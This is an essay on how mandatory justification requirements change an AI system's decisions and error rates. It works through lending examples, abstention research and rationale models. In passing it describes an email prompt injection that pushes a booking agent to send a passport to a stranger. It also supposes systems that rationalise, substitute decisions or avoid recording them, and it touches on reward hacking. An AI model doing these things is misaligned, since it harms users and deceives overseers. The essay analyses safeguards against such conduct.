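# How Mandatory Justification Requirements Change Which Decisions an AI System Makes

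## What is a justification requirement, and what can a system do when it cannot meet it?

A justification requirement is a rule that a decision takes effect only if the decision-maker gives a justification and a checker (a person, a model or a program) accepts it. Judges and civil servants have long worked under roughly similar rules. Designers now build them into AI systems. For example, an agent may have to attach a proof before it can spend money, or a model may have to quote a passage before it can answer a question.

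Suppose a lending system estimates how likely applicants are to repay, and may refuse a loan only if it can state an acceptable reason, but needs no reason to approve one. It predicts that an applicant with a clean credit record will default, because of a pattern across about two hundred small features of the applicant's bank statements. If the system is usually right about such applicants, it has good grounds for refusing, but it can't state an acceptable reason because nobody has a name for the pattern.

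The example simplifies the real American rules on consumer credit. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, a lender that refuses credit must disclose its specific principal reasons, while a lender that approves can just hand over the card or the money. Under the rule as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender cannot give failure to reach a qualifying score as a reason. The difficulty of giving specific reasons is older than machine learning. BankersOnline's *ACTION AUDIT*, a trade article from 2003, describes lenders who simply "know" that a borrower is a bad risk but cannot think of a specific reason, and advises them to think harder until they work out how they know. This anecdote doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is a good example of a hard-to-articulate case, in which the decision-maker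 can often decide correctly but can seldom produce a justification the checker accepts.

### Justification and explanation

A justification offers grounds to show that a decision is right, in a form that another person or system can check. An explanation describes how the system produced the decision, which may or may not show that it was right. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people subject to automated decisions ask both how a decision was made and whether it was right, and that technical work on explainable AI has mostly answered the first question.

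*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses an older version of the distinction from philosophy, between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In the paper's example, John gives blood because he wants the donation service to test him for a disease. This reason explains his donation but does not justify it, since his own doctor could have tested him without putting any recipient of the blood at risk.

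Babic and colleagues also give the example of Steve, who is refused a loan. LIME, a common explanation tool, builds a simple linear model that closely matches the system's complicated model near Steve's case. The linear model is then used to explain that a somewhat higher income would have secured the loan. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalisation. The tool would give another applicant different coefficients, because a straight line can match a curve closely near one point but not everywhere. So Steve gets neither a reliable account of why the system refused him nor an argument that it treated him properly.

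Under this distinction, the reasons American lenders must give are closer to explanations. The CFPB requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying a debt. The applicant learns which factors counted against them, but not whether the lender was right to use them.

The literature is divided on whether a justification must be the real basis of the decision. Babic and colleagues think it need not be, and point out that appeal judges ordinarily review the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without asking what really moved the judge. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, takes a similar position on credit scoring, noting that nobody expects a judge to provide a record of firing neurons. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues instead that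 a decision record is sufficient only if it states the grounds on which the authority actually decided, partly because a reader cannot tell an accurate account written later from a rationalisation.

The appeal-court view seems good enough for judging one finished decision. But a requirement meant to constrain future decisions needs something closer to Brandes's view, because a decision-maker who can find a respectable reason for either outcome can satisfy every checker without changing any decisions. This matters more when more cases have respectable reasons on both sides.

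The word "justification" is used in different ways. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), it concerns whether to use a model at all for a whole population, and Kolářová and Schmude likewise use it to refer to the norms behind a system's deployment. The justification requirement defined above applies instead to individual decisions.

### Why anyone would want the requirement

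The simplest reason to require a justification is to catch errors before they do harm. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a travel-booking agent that reads a malicious email telling it to send a client's passport to a stranger. The agent tries to comply, but it cannot send the passport because it cannot prove that the recipient is on the approved list. This safeguard works even if nobody notices that the email is malicious.

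Reasons also make appeal possible, since an applicant can hardly contest a rule or fact that the lender never disclosed. They deter abuse too. Babic and colleagues concede that decision-makers can invent justifications, but even an invented one commits its author to a statement that others can attack. Górski recalls the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which authorities relied on opaque risk scores that contributed to discrimination against families, and no better explanation was available than the computer's output. Babic and colleagues add that having to write down a reason may make a human decision-maker stop and think, and that a refused patient is owed a sensible explanation even if it changes nothing.

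One objection is that accuracy is enough, and that insisting on explanations hurts people if a less explainable medical system misdiagnoses fewer patients. Buijsman (2026) also appeals to outcomes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, arguing that an accurate system does not produce accurate decisions if its user cannot tell when to trust it. In one experiment he cites, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly stuck to their first answer when the AI disagreed. In another, with 181 professional recruiters, those assisted by an 85%-accurate system did worse than those assisted by a 75%-accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

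These results weaken the claim that accuracy alone is enough. They are much weaker evidence that justifications would help, and Buijsman accepts that the explanations now available for AI outputs typically fall short of what people want from them. He proposes that a person should be able to explain the final decision, with opaque AI used only in a supporting role.

### What can serve as a justification, and who checks it

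| Form | What the lending system might supply | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof that refusing follows from the bank's written lending limits | A small proof-checking program |
| Quoted evidence | The line in a bank statement that records a missed payment | A program confirms that the line exists; a person or model judges whether it supports refusal |
| Marked rationale | The sentences in the application file on which the decision rests, highlighted | A reader, or a second model that sees only those sentences |
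| Named concepts | A short list of readable factors, such as debt relative to income | A loan officer or auditor who knows what the factors mean |
| Written legal reasons | A letter that sets out the facts, the rule and why the rule applies | A reviewing official or a court |

Ciliberto and colleagues' scheme uses the strictest form of justification requirement. A family and a travel agency sign a contract in a formal language that limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agency's agent works as agents normally do, except that each request to book or pay must include a proof that the contract will still hold afterwards. A program called the Airlock independently determines what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and carries out the request only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the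 agent gets an error message.

Some clauses are hard to treat this way, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular model with a particular prompt, and agree in advance to treat its verdict as true. This moves the judgement from the decision into one of the facts that the proof assumes.

Entries towards the bottom of the table require the checker to use more judgement and be comfortable with the format. Górski reports that lawyers used to facts and chains of argument found texts with machine-marked passages alien.

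### How a right decision can fail the check

A checker is sound if it accepts no justification for a wrong decision, and complete if every right decision has a justification that it accepts. Actual checkers are sound and complete only to a degree. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) calls accepting a false claim a soundness error, and rejecting an honest proof of a true claim a completeness error. Soundness and completeness don't measure how often the system itself is right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) points out that a model can give checkable proofs on some problems and wrong answers on others.

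A proof-checking program can drive both errors close to zero, but only relative to a written specification, which may be incomplete. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a contract that asks for a flight and a hotel but omits the requirement that their dates match, so the checker would accept a useless trip. Human checkers make mistakes even when the specification is good, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bounds a human reviewer's two kinds of error separately. Language models also make mistakes as checkers near the limit of their competence. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the gap in accuracy between answers that a model accepted and answers that it rejected collapsed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, leaving its verdicts little better than chance.

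A correct decision can also be rejected when the checker has made no error. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) gives an example in which a table entry correctly records that 2 squared is 4, but the verifier rejects it because it refers to an earlier step (2 to the power 1 is 2) that is missing from the table. The same answer passes once the table includes that step and the one it depends on (2 to the power 0 is 1). Other justifications exist but take too long to find, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that whether their agent can do its job depends on the ability to find proofs. More searching can supply a missing step, but it won't help the lending system justify its nameless pattern if the accepted vocabulary has no way to describe it.

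### Five ways to respond

Abstention means declining to decide a case. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should reject a case instead of guessing. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system decides itself. Researchers judge abstaining systems on coverage and error together, as in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), because a system can look accurate by deciding very few cases. The fallback is what happens to a case when the checker has accepted no justification: human review, automatic refusal or automatic approval.

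Ordinarily a system abstains because it is unsure. Under a justification requirement it may have to abstain while quite sure, and that difference is the source of most of the worry. But abstaining is only one of the things it can do:

1. Abstain: the lending system marks the application as undecided and passes it to a loan officer.
2. Let the fallback apply: the bank's rules approve any application that the system has not refused within 30 days, so the system does nothing and the loan goes out.
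3. Substitute a more justifiable decision: the system offers a smaller loan, because a limit tied to income is easy to cite, although it expects a default at either size.
4. Rationalise: the system refuses because of the nameless pattern and cites the applicant's short time at their current address, which it would have overlooked in someone it wanted to approve.
5. Act without recording the decision: the system never refuses, and keeps asking for more documents until the applicant gives up.

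Abstaining and letting the fallback apply can look the same to an observer. But an abstaining system flags the case as open, whereas a system that knows what the fallback is can choose that outcome by not responding.

Substitution can improve a decision. The travel agent in the example from Ciliberto and colleagues first tries to book a partner hotel that pays its agency a commission. It cannot prove that the hotel's rating is good enough, so it books a better hotel, which is the result the requirement is meant to produce. Substitution is harmful when the decision that is easier to justify is less likely to be right.

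The BankersOnline article gives an example of rationalisation, in which refusal notices cite "insufficient collateral" to customers who had applied for unsecured credit. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of evasion, from a survey of 100 people who work with algorithmic systems about the effects of record-keeping. Fifty-eight said that it had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade it, and one described colleagues altering data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. These are impressions from an online panel, and keeping records is a looser demand than justifying each decision. They make evasion by people a real possibility, but give little indication of how common it is and no direct evidence about evasion by software.

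### The two claims

The shift claim is that a justification requirement moves decisions toward cases that are easy to formalise. In the lending example, refusals would fall more on applicants with a flaw the system can cite and less on equally risky applicants without one. A test would run the same system on the same cases with and without the requirement. However, hard-to-state cases may also be harder to decide in general, and a system that gave up only the decisions it would have got wrong would be behaving sensibly. The test should therefore compare easy-to-state and hard-to-state cases that the system decided equally well without the requirement. If the requirement makes the system give up decisions at the same rate in both groups, that counts against the shift claim.

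The concentration claim is that errors become concentrated in cases where the reasons are hard to articulate. This claim would be doubtful if the error rate in those cases rose no more than it did elsewhere, or if it fell because the requirement stopped bad decisions there too. The error count has to include errors that result from the fallback. A loan that is issued by default and never repaid is an error, even though the system declined to decide on it. Leaving out such cases can make the system look better as its results get worse.

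Some ways these two claims can fail are more reassuring than others. If a bank sends every refusal it cannot explain to an excellent loan officer, its decisions may shift a lot without any concentration of errors. A system that can produce a plausible justification for any decision would refute both claims, because it would decide every case as it did before.

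## How does the requirement change error rates?

Research on abstention, also called selective prediction or classification with a reject option, usually has the system give each case a confidence score and decide only the cases that score above a threshold. A justification requirement replaces the threshold with the checker's verdict, which may be only weakly related to whether the decision is right.

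### Abstaining when confidence is low

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the optimal rule from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Each abstention carries a fixed penalty, and the system abstains whenever the expected error of its best available decision is higher than that penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong loan decision and 0.2 for an abstention, the system should decide the applications on which it has less than a 20% chance of being wrong and abstain on those with more.

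The penalty for abstaining can be hard to set, but if another decision-maker takes over and all mistakes matter equally, it should equal that decision-maker's error rate. For a loan officer who is wrong 20% of the time, the penalty is 0.2. Chow's rule then sends each application to the system or the officer, whichever is less likely to get it wrong.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study the trade-off between coverage and selective error, which they call risk, without assigning a cost. A bank, for example, might want to know how many applications the system can decide if at most 2% of those decisions may be wrong. The trade-off runs from a system that decides every case with as few mistakes as it can to one that never makes a mistake. El-Yaniv and Wiener found the best possible strategy for never making a mistake, assuming that one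 of the candidate rules is exactly right. The system keeps every candidate rule that fits its training examples and decides a new case only if all of those rules agree.

Suppose a system decides a case only when all the candidate rules that fit its training data agree. This is close to a justification requirement with a perfectly sound checker, because the decision follows logically from the data if the true rule is among the candidates. When the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of undecided cases shrinks quickly as training examples accumulate. But there are infinitely many linear classifiers, and for these El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of cases on which any learner that guarantees zero error has to reject every case. Requiring certainty can therefore prevent a system from deciding anything, even if it would usually have been right.

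For less extreme demands, the result depends on how the score ranks the cases. Franc and colleagues prove that a score on any scale allows optimal abstention if it ranks cases by their expected error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the accuracy lost through a bad ranking "ranking error". They found that rescaling confidence scores to improve calibration, a common practice, does little to reduce this error because it rarely changes the order of the cases.

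### Replacing confidence with a justification

If a justification score replaces the confidence score, it will not necessarily rank cases by expected error. The justification score is the chance that the checker accepts a justification for the system's decision. A short credit history, for example, is easy to cite whether or not it predicts default in a given case. Confidence and the quality of a justification may well be correlated in practice, but that has to be measured.

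Suppose the bank makes the lending system justify approvals as well as refusals, and 1,000 applications come in. In 700 of them, the relevant considerations are easy to put into words, and the system would decide 90% of these correctly without the requirement. In the other 300, the considerations are hard to put into words, and it would decide 85% correctly. Without the requirement, it would therefore make 70 errors in the easy cases and 45 in the hard ones, or 115 in total (11.5%).

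The checker accepts a justification in 95% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. We first assume that, within each type of case, it accepts justifications for right and wrong decisions equally often. The system then decides 665 easy applications and 60 hard ones, 725 in all. The expected number of errors is 66.5 in the easy cases and 9 in the hard ones, or 75.5 in total, which gives a selective error of 10.4%.

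A bank that published only its selective error would report an improvement from 11.5% to 10.4%, although the checker has not screened out any errors. The improvement comes from a change in the mix of cases. Hard applications make up 30% of those received but only 8% of those the system decides, and the system happened to be worse at them. If it had been right in 95% of the hard cases, the same checker would have raised selective error from 8.5% to 9.6%.

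Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts all its correct decisions before any of its wrong ones. The lending system gets 885 of the 1,000 applications right, so an ideal ranking would let it decide 725 of them without error. The justification score falls 10.4 percentage points short of that accuracy. No real score would reach the ideal, but the comparison shows how little information about correctness this checker adds.

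### What happens to the other 275 applications

The remaining 275 applications, 35 easy and 240 hard, go to the fallback. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) restates Chow's trade-off as the error rate plus a weight times the rejection rate. If the error rate counts the system's mistakes as a share of all cases, and the weight is the fallback's error rate, this sum is the total error rate of the system and fallback combined.

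Total errors rise to 185.5, 61% more than with no requirement, if the fallback is wrong 40% of the time, and fall to 103 if it is wrong 10% of the time. They stay the same if it is wrong 14.4% of the time, because the system would have made 39.5 errors in the 275 cases the fallback receives. In general, a requirement reduces total errors only if the fallback makes fewer errors on the cases it receives than the system would have made.

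The table splits the errors by type of case, assuming for simplicity that the fallback is equally good at both.

| | Errors in 700 easy cases | Errors in 300 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 70 (10%) | 45 (15%) | 115 |
| Requirement, fallback wrong 40% of the time | 80.5 (11.5%) | 105 (35%) | 185.5 |
| Requirement, fallback wrong 14.4% of the time | 71.5 (10.2%) | 43.5 (14.5%) | 115 |
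| Requirement, fallback wrong 10% of the time | 70 (10%) | 33 (11%) | 103 |

The shift claim holds with any fallback, because the system gives up 80% of its hard decisions and only 5% of its easy ones. Whether the concentration claim holds depends on how often the fallback is wrong. Hard cases account for 39% of all errors without the requirement. With it, they account for 57% if the fallback is wrong 40% of the time, and 32% if it is wrong 10% of the time. On these numbers, the error rate rises more in hard cases than in easy ones only if the fallback is wrong more than about 15% of the time.

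The overall error rate therefore depends heavily on the fallback, whose own error rate is harder to estimate than it appears from the table. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that research on "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to hand a case to someone else, usually assumes a human expert and models that expert's performance. But the ranking systems studied in the paper often fall back on an automated default when they abstain. A default such as "refuse every undecided application" is wrong about everyone who deserved a loan, so an error rate of 40% is quite possible.

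Human reviewers' error rates change as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models experts who improve as they warm up and then get worse as they tire, and criticises existing systems for handing over equally difficult cases whether the expert is fresh or exhausted. A loan officer who is wrong 10% of the time on a light workload may exceed the 14.4% break-even point when given 275 extra files, most of them hard to explain in words.

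Handing a case to a person can also lose evidence. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a machine has access to one feature of a case and an expert has access to another. However they divide the cases, they are right half the time, while a predictor that combines the machine's signal with the expert's feature does better. The bank's loan officer is in a similar position if the system hands over an application without its estimate. The system was right on 85% of the hard applications, but the officer has to assess them without its estimates because nobody could name the pattern.

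### A checker that catches mistakes

The requirement is mainly meant to stop bad decisions, so it is unfair to test it with a checker that accepts right and wrong decisions equally often. Suppose instead that the checker accepts wrong decisions one fifth as often as right ones. It still accepts 95% of right decisions in easy cases and 20% in hard cases, but it now accepts only 19% of wrong decisions in easy cases and 4% in hard cases.

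The system then decides about 665 applications, a coverage of 66.5%, and makes about 15 errors. Selective error falls to 2.3%, and this time the improvement is mostly real. The fallback now receives about 335 applications, but these include 100 of the 115 that the system would have gotten wrong. The break-even point therefore rises to 29.8%, so even a fairly mediocre reviewer now makes the requirement worthwhile. A fallback that is wrong 40% of the time still increases total errors, from 115 to 149.

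Hard applications are still only 8% of those the system decides, because the checker rejects four out of five correct decisions in hard cases and only one in twenty in easy cases. Catching more errors makes the checker sounder but doesn't reduce this incompleteness. A designer who makes that improvement should therefore expect lower selective error, but should not expect the system to decide more of the hard cases.

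A requirement can reduce total errors while concentrating them in hard cases. With this better checker and a fallback that is wrong 25% of the time, total errors fall from 115 to 99. Errors in easy cases halve, from 70 to 35, but errors in hard cases rise from 45 to 64. Total errors fall and hard-case errors rise for any fallback error rate between 17.5% and 29.8%. A bank that looked only at the total would call the requirement a success and miss that applicants whose circumstances are hard to put into words were worse off than before.

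### Changing the decision to one that passes

In the cases so far, the system has either made the decision it rated best or made none. In substitution, it makes a different decision that it can justify, so the error rate has to be calculated separately. Suppose an applicant has an irregular freelance income, and the system rates approval as the better decision, with a 70% chance of being right. It has no acceptable reason for approving, because its evidence is another pattern without a name, but it can cite "irregular income" as an acceptable reason for refusing.

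Across 100 such applicants, approving all of them would produce 30 errors and refusing all of them would produce 70. Yet the refusals would look good on record, because every applicant would have a decision and an accepted reason on file. Substituted decisions are harder to detect than abstentions, which leave a visible gap, because they look like any other decision.

The expected error of attempting a decision is the chance that the checker accepts it times the chance that it is wrong, plus the chance that the checker rejects it times the fallback's error rate. The checker always rejects an approval of the freelancer, so the expected error of attempting one is the fallback's error rate. It always accepts a refusal, which has a 70% chance of being wrong. A system designed only to minimize total errors would therefore hand the case over unless the fallback was wrong more than 70% of the time.

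So the requirement alone doesn't cause harmful substitution in a system that aims for accuracy. Something must also discourage abstaining, such as a target for the number of cases decided. If the fallback is wrong 40% of the time, a penalty for abstaining of slightly more than 0.3 of an error per case is enough to make the system refuse. Training can create such a penalty unintentionally, for example by giving no credit for cases the system leaves open.

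An automatic fallback can produce the same harm even if the system makes no substitution. If the bank refuses every undecided application and the system abstains on all 100 freelancers, 70 of them will still be wrongly refused. Rules that require reasons for only one of the two outcomes, as American credit law does for refusals, create an incentive to choose the other outcome.

A better checker that accepted every right refusal but only one in five of the wrong ones would let through 14 wrong refusals instead of 70, and send another 56 applications to the fallback. To do this, it would have to check whether the stated reason supports refusing the particular applicant, not just whether it is true, because "irregular income" is true of all 100.

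### Evidence from confidence scores

The lending figures are invented, but experiments on ordinary confidence scores show that abstention can affect different kinds of cases very differently. In an early and influential paper, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used five datasets on which standard models were known to rely on misleading shortcuts, such as guessing the type of bird in a photo from whether the background was land or water. They let the models abstain when unsure and measured each group's accuracy separately.

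Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained much less. On MultiNLI, where the task is to identify how two sentences are logically related, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photos, accuracy in the worst group fell.

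Jones and colleagues explain this by looking at how confident the models were when they were wrong. Abstention removes the least confident predictions. The predictions that remain are mostly correct in a group where the model is usually right, but they can be mostly wrong in a group where a shortcut misleads it more than half the time. Abstaining can then raise the error rate for that group. In one of their datasets, for example, models that look for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays can learn to look for the chest tubes used to treat it. They then fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

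Jones and colleagues avoided this effect by training models to do as well as possible on their worst group. Accuracy was then more even before any abstaining, and abstaining improved it for every group. This training needed labels showing which group each example belonged to. For a justification requirement, the equivalent would be knowing in advance which cases are hard to articulate. Jones and colleagues also left open how to count the harm from abstaining, which the lending example suggests can be much of the total harm.

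*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) proves that a system that can abstain will have equal coverage, meaning it answers the same share of cases in every group, at every threshold only if its score is statistically independent of group. The paper tests three models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions, with thresholds set to answer about 80% of cases. On the bird photos, a common confidence score left the least-answered group 13 to 22 points below average coverage. A different score cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On another dataset, the second score raised error in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points and did not reliably make coverage more even.

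In the lending example, the corresponding gap between overall coverage (72.5%) and coverage of hard cases (20%) is 52.5 points. No choice of score can remove this gap entirely, because a low acceptance rate is part of what makes a case hard to articulate. In that sense, the shift is built into the requirement whenever such cases exist. How many there are, how well the system decides them and what the fallback does with them have to be measured.

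Sending difficult cases to people does not guarantee fairness either. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls this "far from a neutral fix", because models tend to be least certain about groups under-represented in their data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises a similar concern about small subgroups, and proposes deciding their cases by consistency with the larger groups they belong to. Its system abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

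*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, in which the system also withholds predictions that look discriminatory and gives the human reviewer a readable rule explaining the concern. In one example, 90% of Black people with a master's degree are labelled as low earners, against 40% of other people with the same degree. The system gives a readable reason for abstaining instead of for deciding, which seems a promising way to better inform the reviewer. It still leaves out suspicions that can't be expressed as a rule of this kind.

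All of these studies concern confidence, and they define groups by things like background or race, not by how easily someone could state a reason. They show that a gate can improve the average while failing on particular kinds of case, but they don't measure how large the effect of a justification requirement is.

### Where effort goes over time

The arithmetic so far assumes the system's accuracy is fixed, but over months or years, the people who build and train it will respond to what the requirement rewards. The standard economic account of this kind of response is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for results on a measured task makes the worker try harder at it and put less effort into the others.

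Their main example is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show when the critics are right. If the worker doesn't mind risk, or the measurement is exact, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much extra effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. When the tasks compete for the same attention, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate is lower than it would be for the measured task alone, and can be negative.

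Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus rate for a measurable task is sometimes zero. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. If the job is worthless without care, and each hour spent on finishing on time leaves one less hour for care, a fixed wage is better than any bonus for punctuality. The proof assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus. Any bonus would then shift all of the builder's effort to finishing on time.

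A justification requirement measures whether the system's justifications are accepted, but not whether it is right in cases where the reasons are hard to articulate. A team whose system is judged on its accepted decisions has good reason to collect data on easy cases and little reason to improve on hard ones, where decisions are rarely accepted. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to the model itself, which is assumed to shift effort toward whatever its designers evaluate. The comparison is looser there because a model has no working day to divide between tasks, but training that rewards only accepted decisions could have a similar effect.

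The prediction reverses if the tasks help each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls tasks substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Searching for a reason might teach a team, or a model, something about hard cases that it would otherwise have missed. The old advice to lenders to work out how they "know" that a borrower is a bad risk is based on the same idea. If the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding justifications should improve the unmeasured work too. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory doesn't determine whether the tasks are substitutes or complements in a given system.

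If the tasks are substitutes, the drift can distort later judgements of the requirement. With the checker that can't tell right from wrong, for example, the lending system might after a few years be right in 93% of easy cases but only 75% of hard ones. Its selective error would have fallen from 10.4% to 8.5%, but without the requirement it would now make 124 errors per 1,000 applications, up from 115. The break-even point would have risen from 14.4% to 22.7%.

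Now suppose the fallback is wrong 20% of the time. In that case, introducing the requirement raised the bank's total errors from 115 to 130.5 per thousand applications. After the drift, the total with the requirement is about 117. If the bank switched the requirement off for a while to test it, errors would rise to 124, and the bank would conclude that the requirement was preventing about seven errors per thousand applications. But 117 is still more than the 115 errors the bank made before it required justifications.

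## What does a classifier lose when it may use only readable reasons?

In the lending calculations, the system decided first and then looked for a justification. Some classifiers must instead identify readable reasons first and decide using only those. Such a classifier always has a reason to show, so it never has to abstain for lack of one. But if the readable reasons leave out something important, it will get more cases wrong. The lending system, for example, would have to ignore the pattern it could not name and judge the applicant on the factors it could list.

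The accuracy lost to this restriction is fairly easy to measure. Researchers train one model with the restriction and one without it on the same data, then compare how often each is right.

### Deciding from a few marked words

In a rationale model, a selector marks some words or sentences in a text, and a predictor makes the decision from those alone. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced the design in 2016. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) explain in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* that the predictor learns to give the right answer from the marked words, while the selector learns to mark words that help the predictor. The selector can be trained without anyone labelling which words matter.

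*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model must judge whether a reviewer liked a beer's appearance. The review praises the beer's "very appealing copper reddish color", but the researchers have added an unrelated sentence about tea that looks horrible. The selector leaves "horrible" out of the rationale, so the predictor doesn't receive the word and correctly classifies the review as positive. An ordinary model that processes the whole text gets it wrong.

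The table gives the accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured before they added misleading sentences to the texts. VIB and SPECTRA are rationale models that choose what to mark in different ways. For three of the tasks, the researchers also trained a version of VIB on examples in which the relevant sentences were already labelled.

| Task | Whole text | VIB | SPECTRA | VIB trained with labelled evidence |
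|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews (appearance) | 93.8% | 93.8% | 95.4% | – |
| Hotel reviews (cleanliness) | 99.5% | 94.0% | 94.5% | – |
| FEVER (checking a claim against a passage) | 90.7% | 87.8% | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| MultiRC (questions that need several sentences) | 70.7% | 65.4% | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage; score gives partial credit) | 87.2 | 77.1 | 65.5 | 86.5 |

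The loss ranges from nothing on beer reviews to more than 20 points on SQuAD. VIB loses ten points on SQuAD, but less than one if it is told during training which sentence contains the answer. Most of its loss therefore came from selecting the wrong sentence rather than from having to answer from an extract.

These models are small by current standards, but more recent comparisons also find lower performance. Brinner and Zarrieß tested four rationale models on identifying, from a paper's abstract, which of ten hypotheses about invasive species the paper addressed. A standard classifier had an F1 score of 0.776 (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and falls if a model misses correct labels or assigns wrong ones). The rationale models scored between 0.618 and 0.753. On movie reviews, an easier task, the standard classifier scored 0.965 and the rationale models between 0.930 and 0.955.

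Brinner and Zarrieß's own model matched the standard classifier on both tasks because it classifies the full text and separately learns to mark the words that influenced its decision. The marked words explain the decision but don't limit what it can depend on.

### When less text is better

Restricting a classifier to readable reasons can also improve its accuracy. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) gave a language model only the passages that people had marked as evidence. On four of six datasets, the model did better with these passages than with the whole text under at least one of the two training methods. Removing the other text may have helped because irrelevant text can mislead a classifier.

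However, this result is better evidence of what a perfect selector could achieve than of what real ones can. The people who marked the passages had understood the text, so their choices contain information that a selector would have to work out, and may even reveal the answer. In one of the datasets, E-SNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People marked close to 40% of the words when the sentence followed and only 16% when the answer was "neither", so a model trained on the extracts could learn something about the answer from their length alone.

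The restriction can also protect a model from manipulation, but only if the selector doesn't pick out the misleading text. When Chen and colleagues added misleading sentences to the beer reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.5% for the ordinary model, which read everything, but only to 88.0% for VIB. On hotel reviews VIB did worse, falling to 59.3% while the ordinary model fell only to 79.3%. The hotel selector had learned to mark words like "dirty" wherever they appeared, and marked them 98.5% of the time even in a sentence about someone's car.

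Some reasons are also missing from the text, so no selector can mark them. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that reads the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case, selects some paragraphs, and predicts from those which articles of the human rights convention the applicant accused the state of violating. The model should ignore a paragraph about where the applicant was born, and keep one where the applicant describes being beaten by police after an arrest, because that suggests a violation of the ban on torture.

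The facts of a case are usually enough to predict the accusation, but Chalkidis and colleagues note that the court's ruling is much harder to predict because rulings rely heavily on earlier cases. A model that can only mark paragraphs in the case file cannot cite those earlier cases.

### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts whether certain named concepts are present and then decides from those predictions alone. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of diagnosing melanoma from a photo of a patient's skin. The first part of the model estimates whether the photo shows dots or streaks, which clinicians look for. The second part estimates the risk of melanoma from these estimates, without access to the photo.

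Suppose the first part reports dots on skin that has none. A clinician can see the mistake and change the answer to "no dots", and the second part then recalculates the risk. This is an advantage over an opaque model, which gives the clinician nothing to correct. But the diagnosis can't take into account a warning sign in the photo that isn't on the list.

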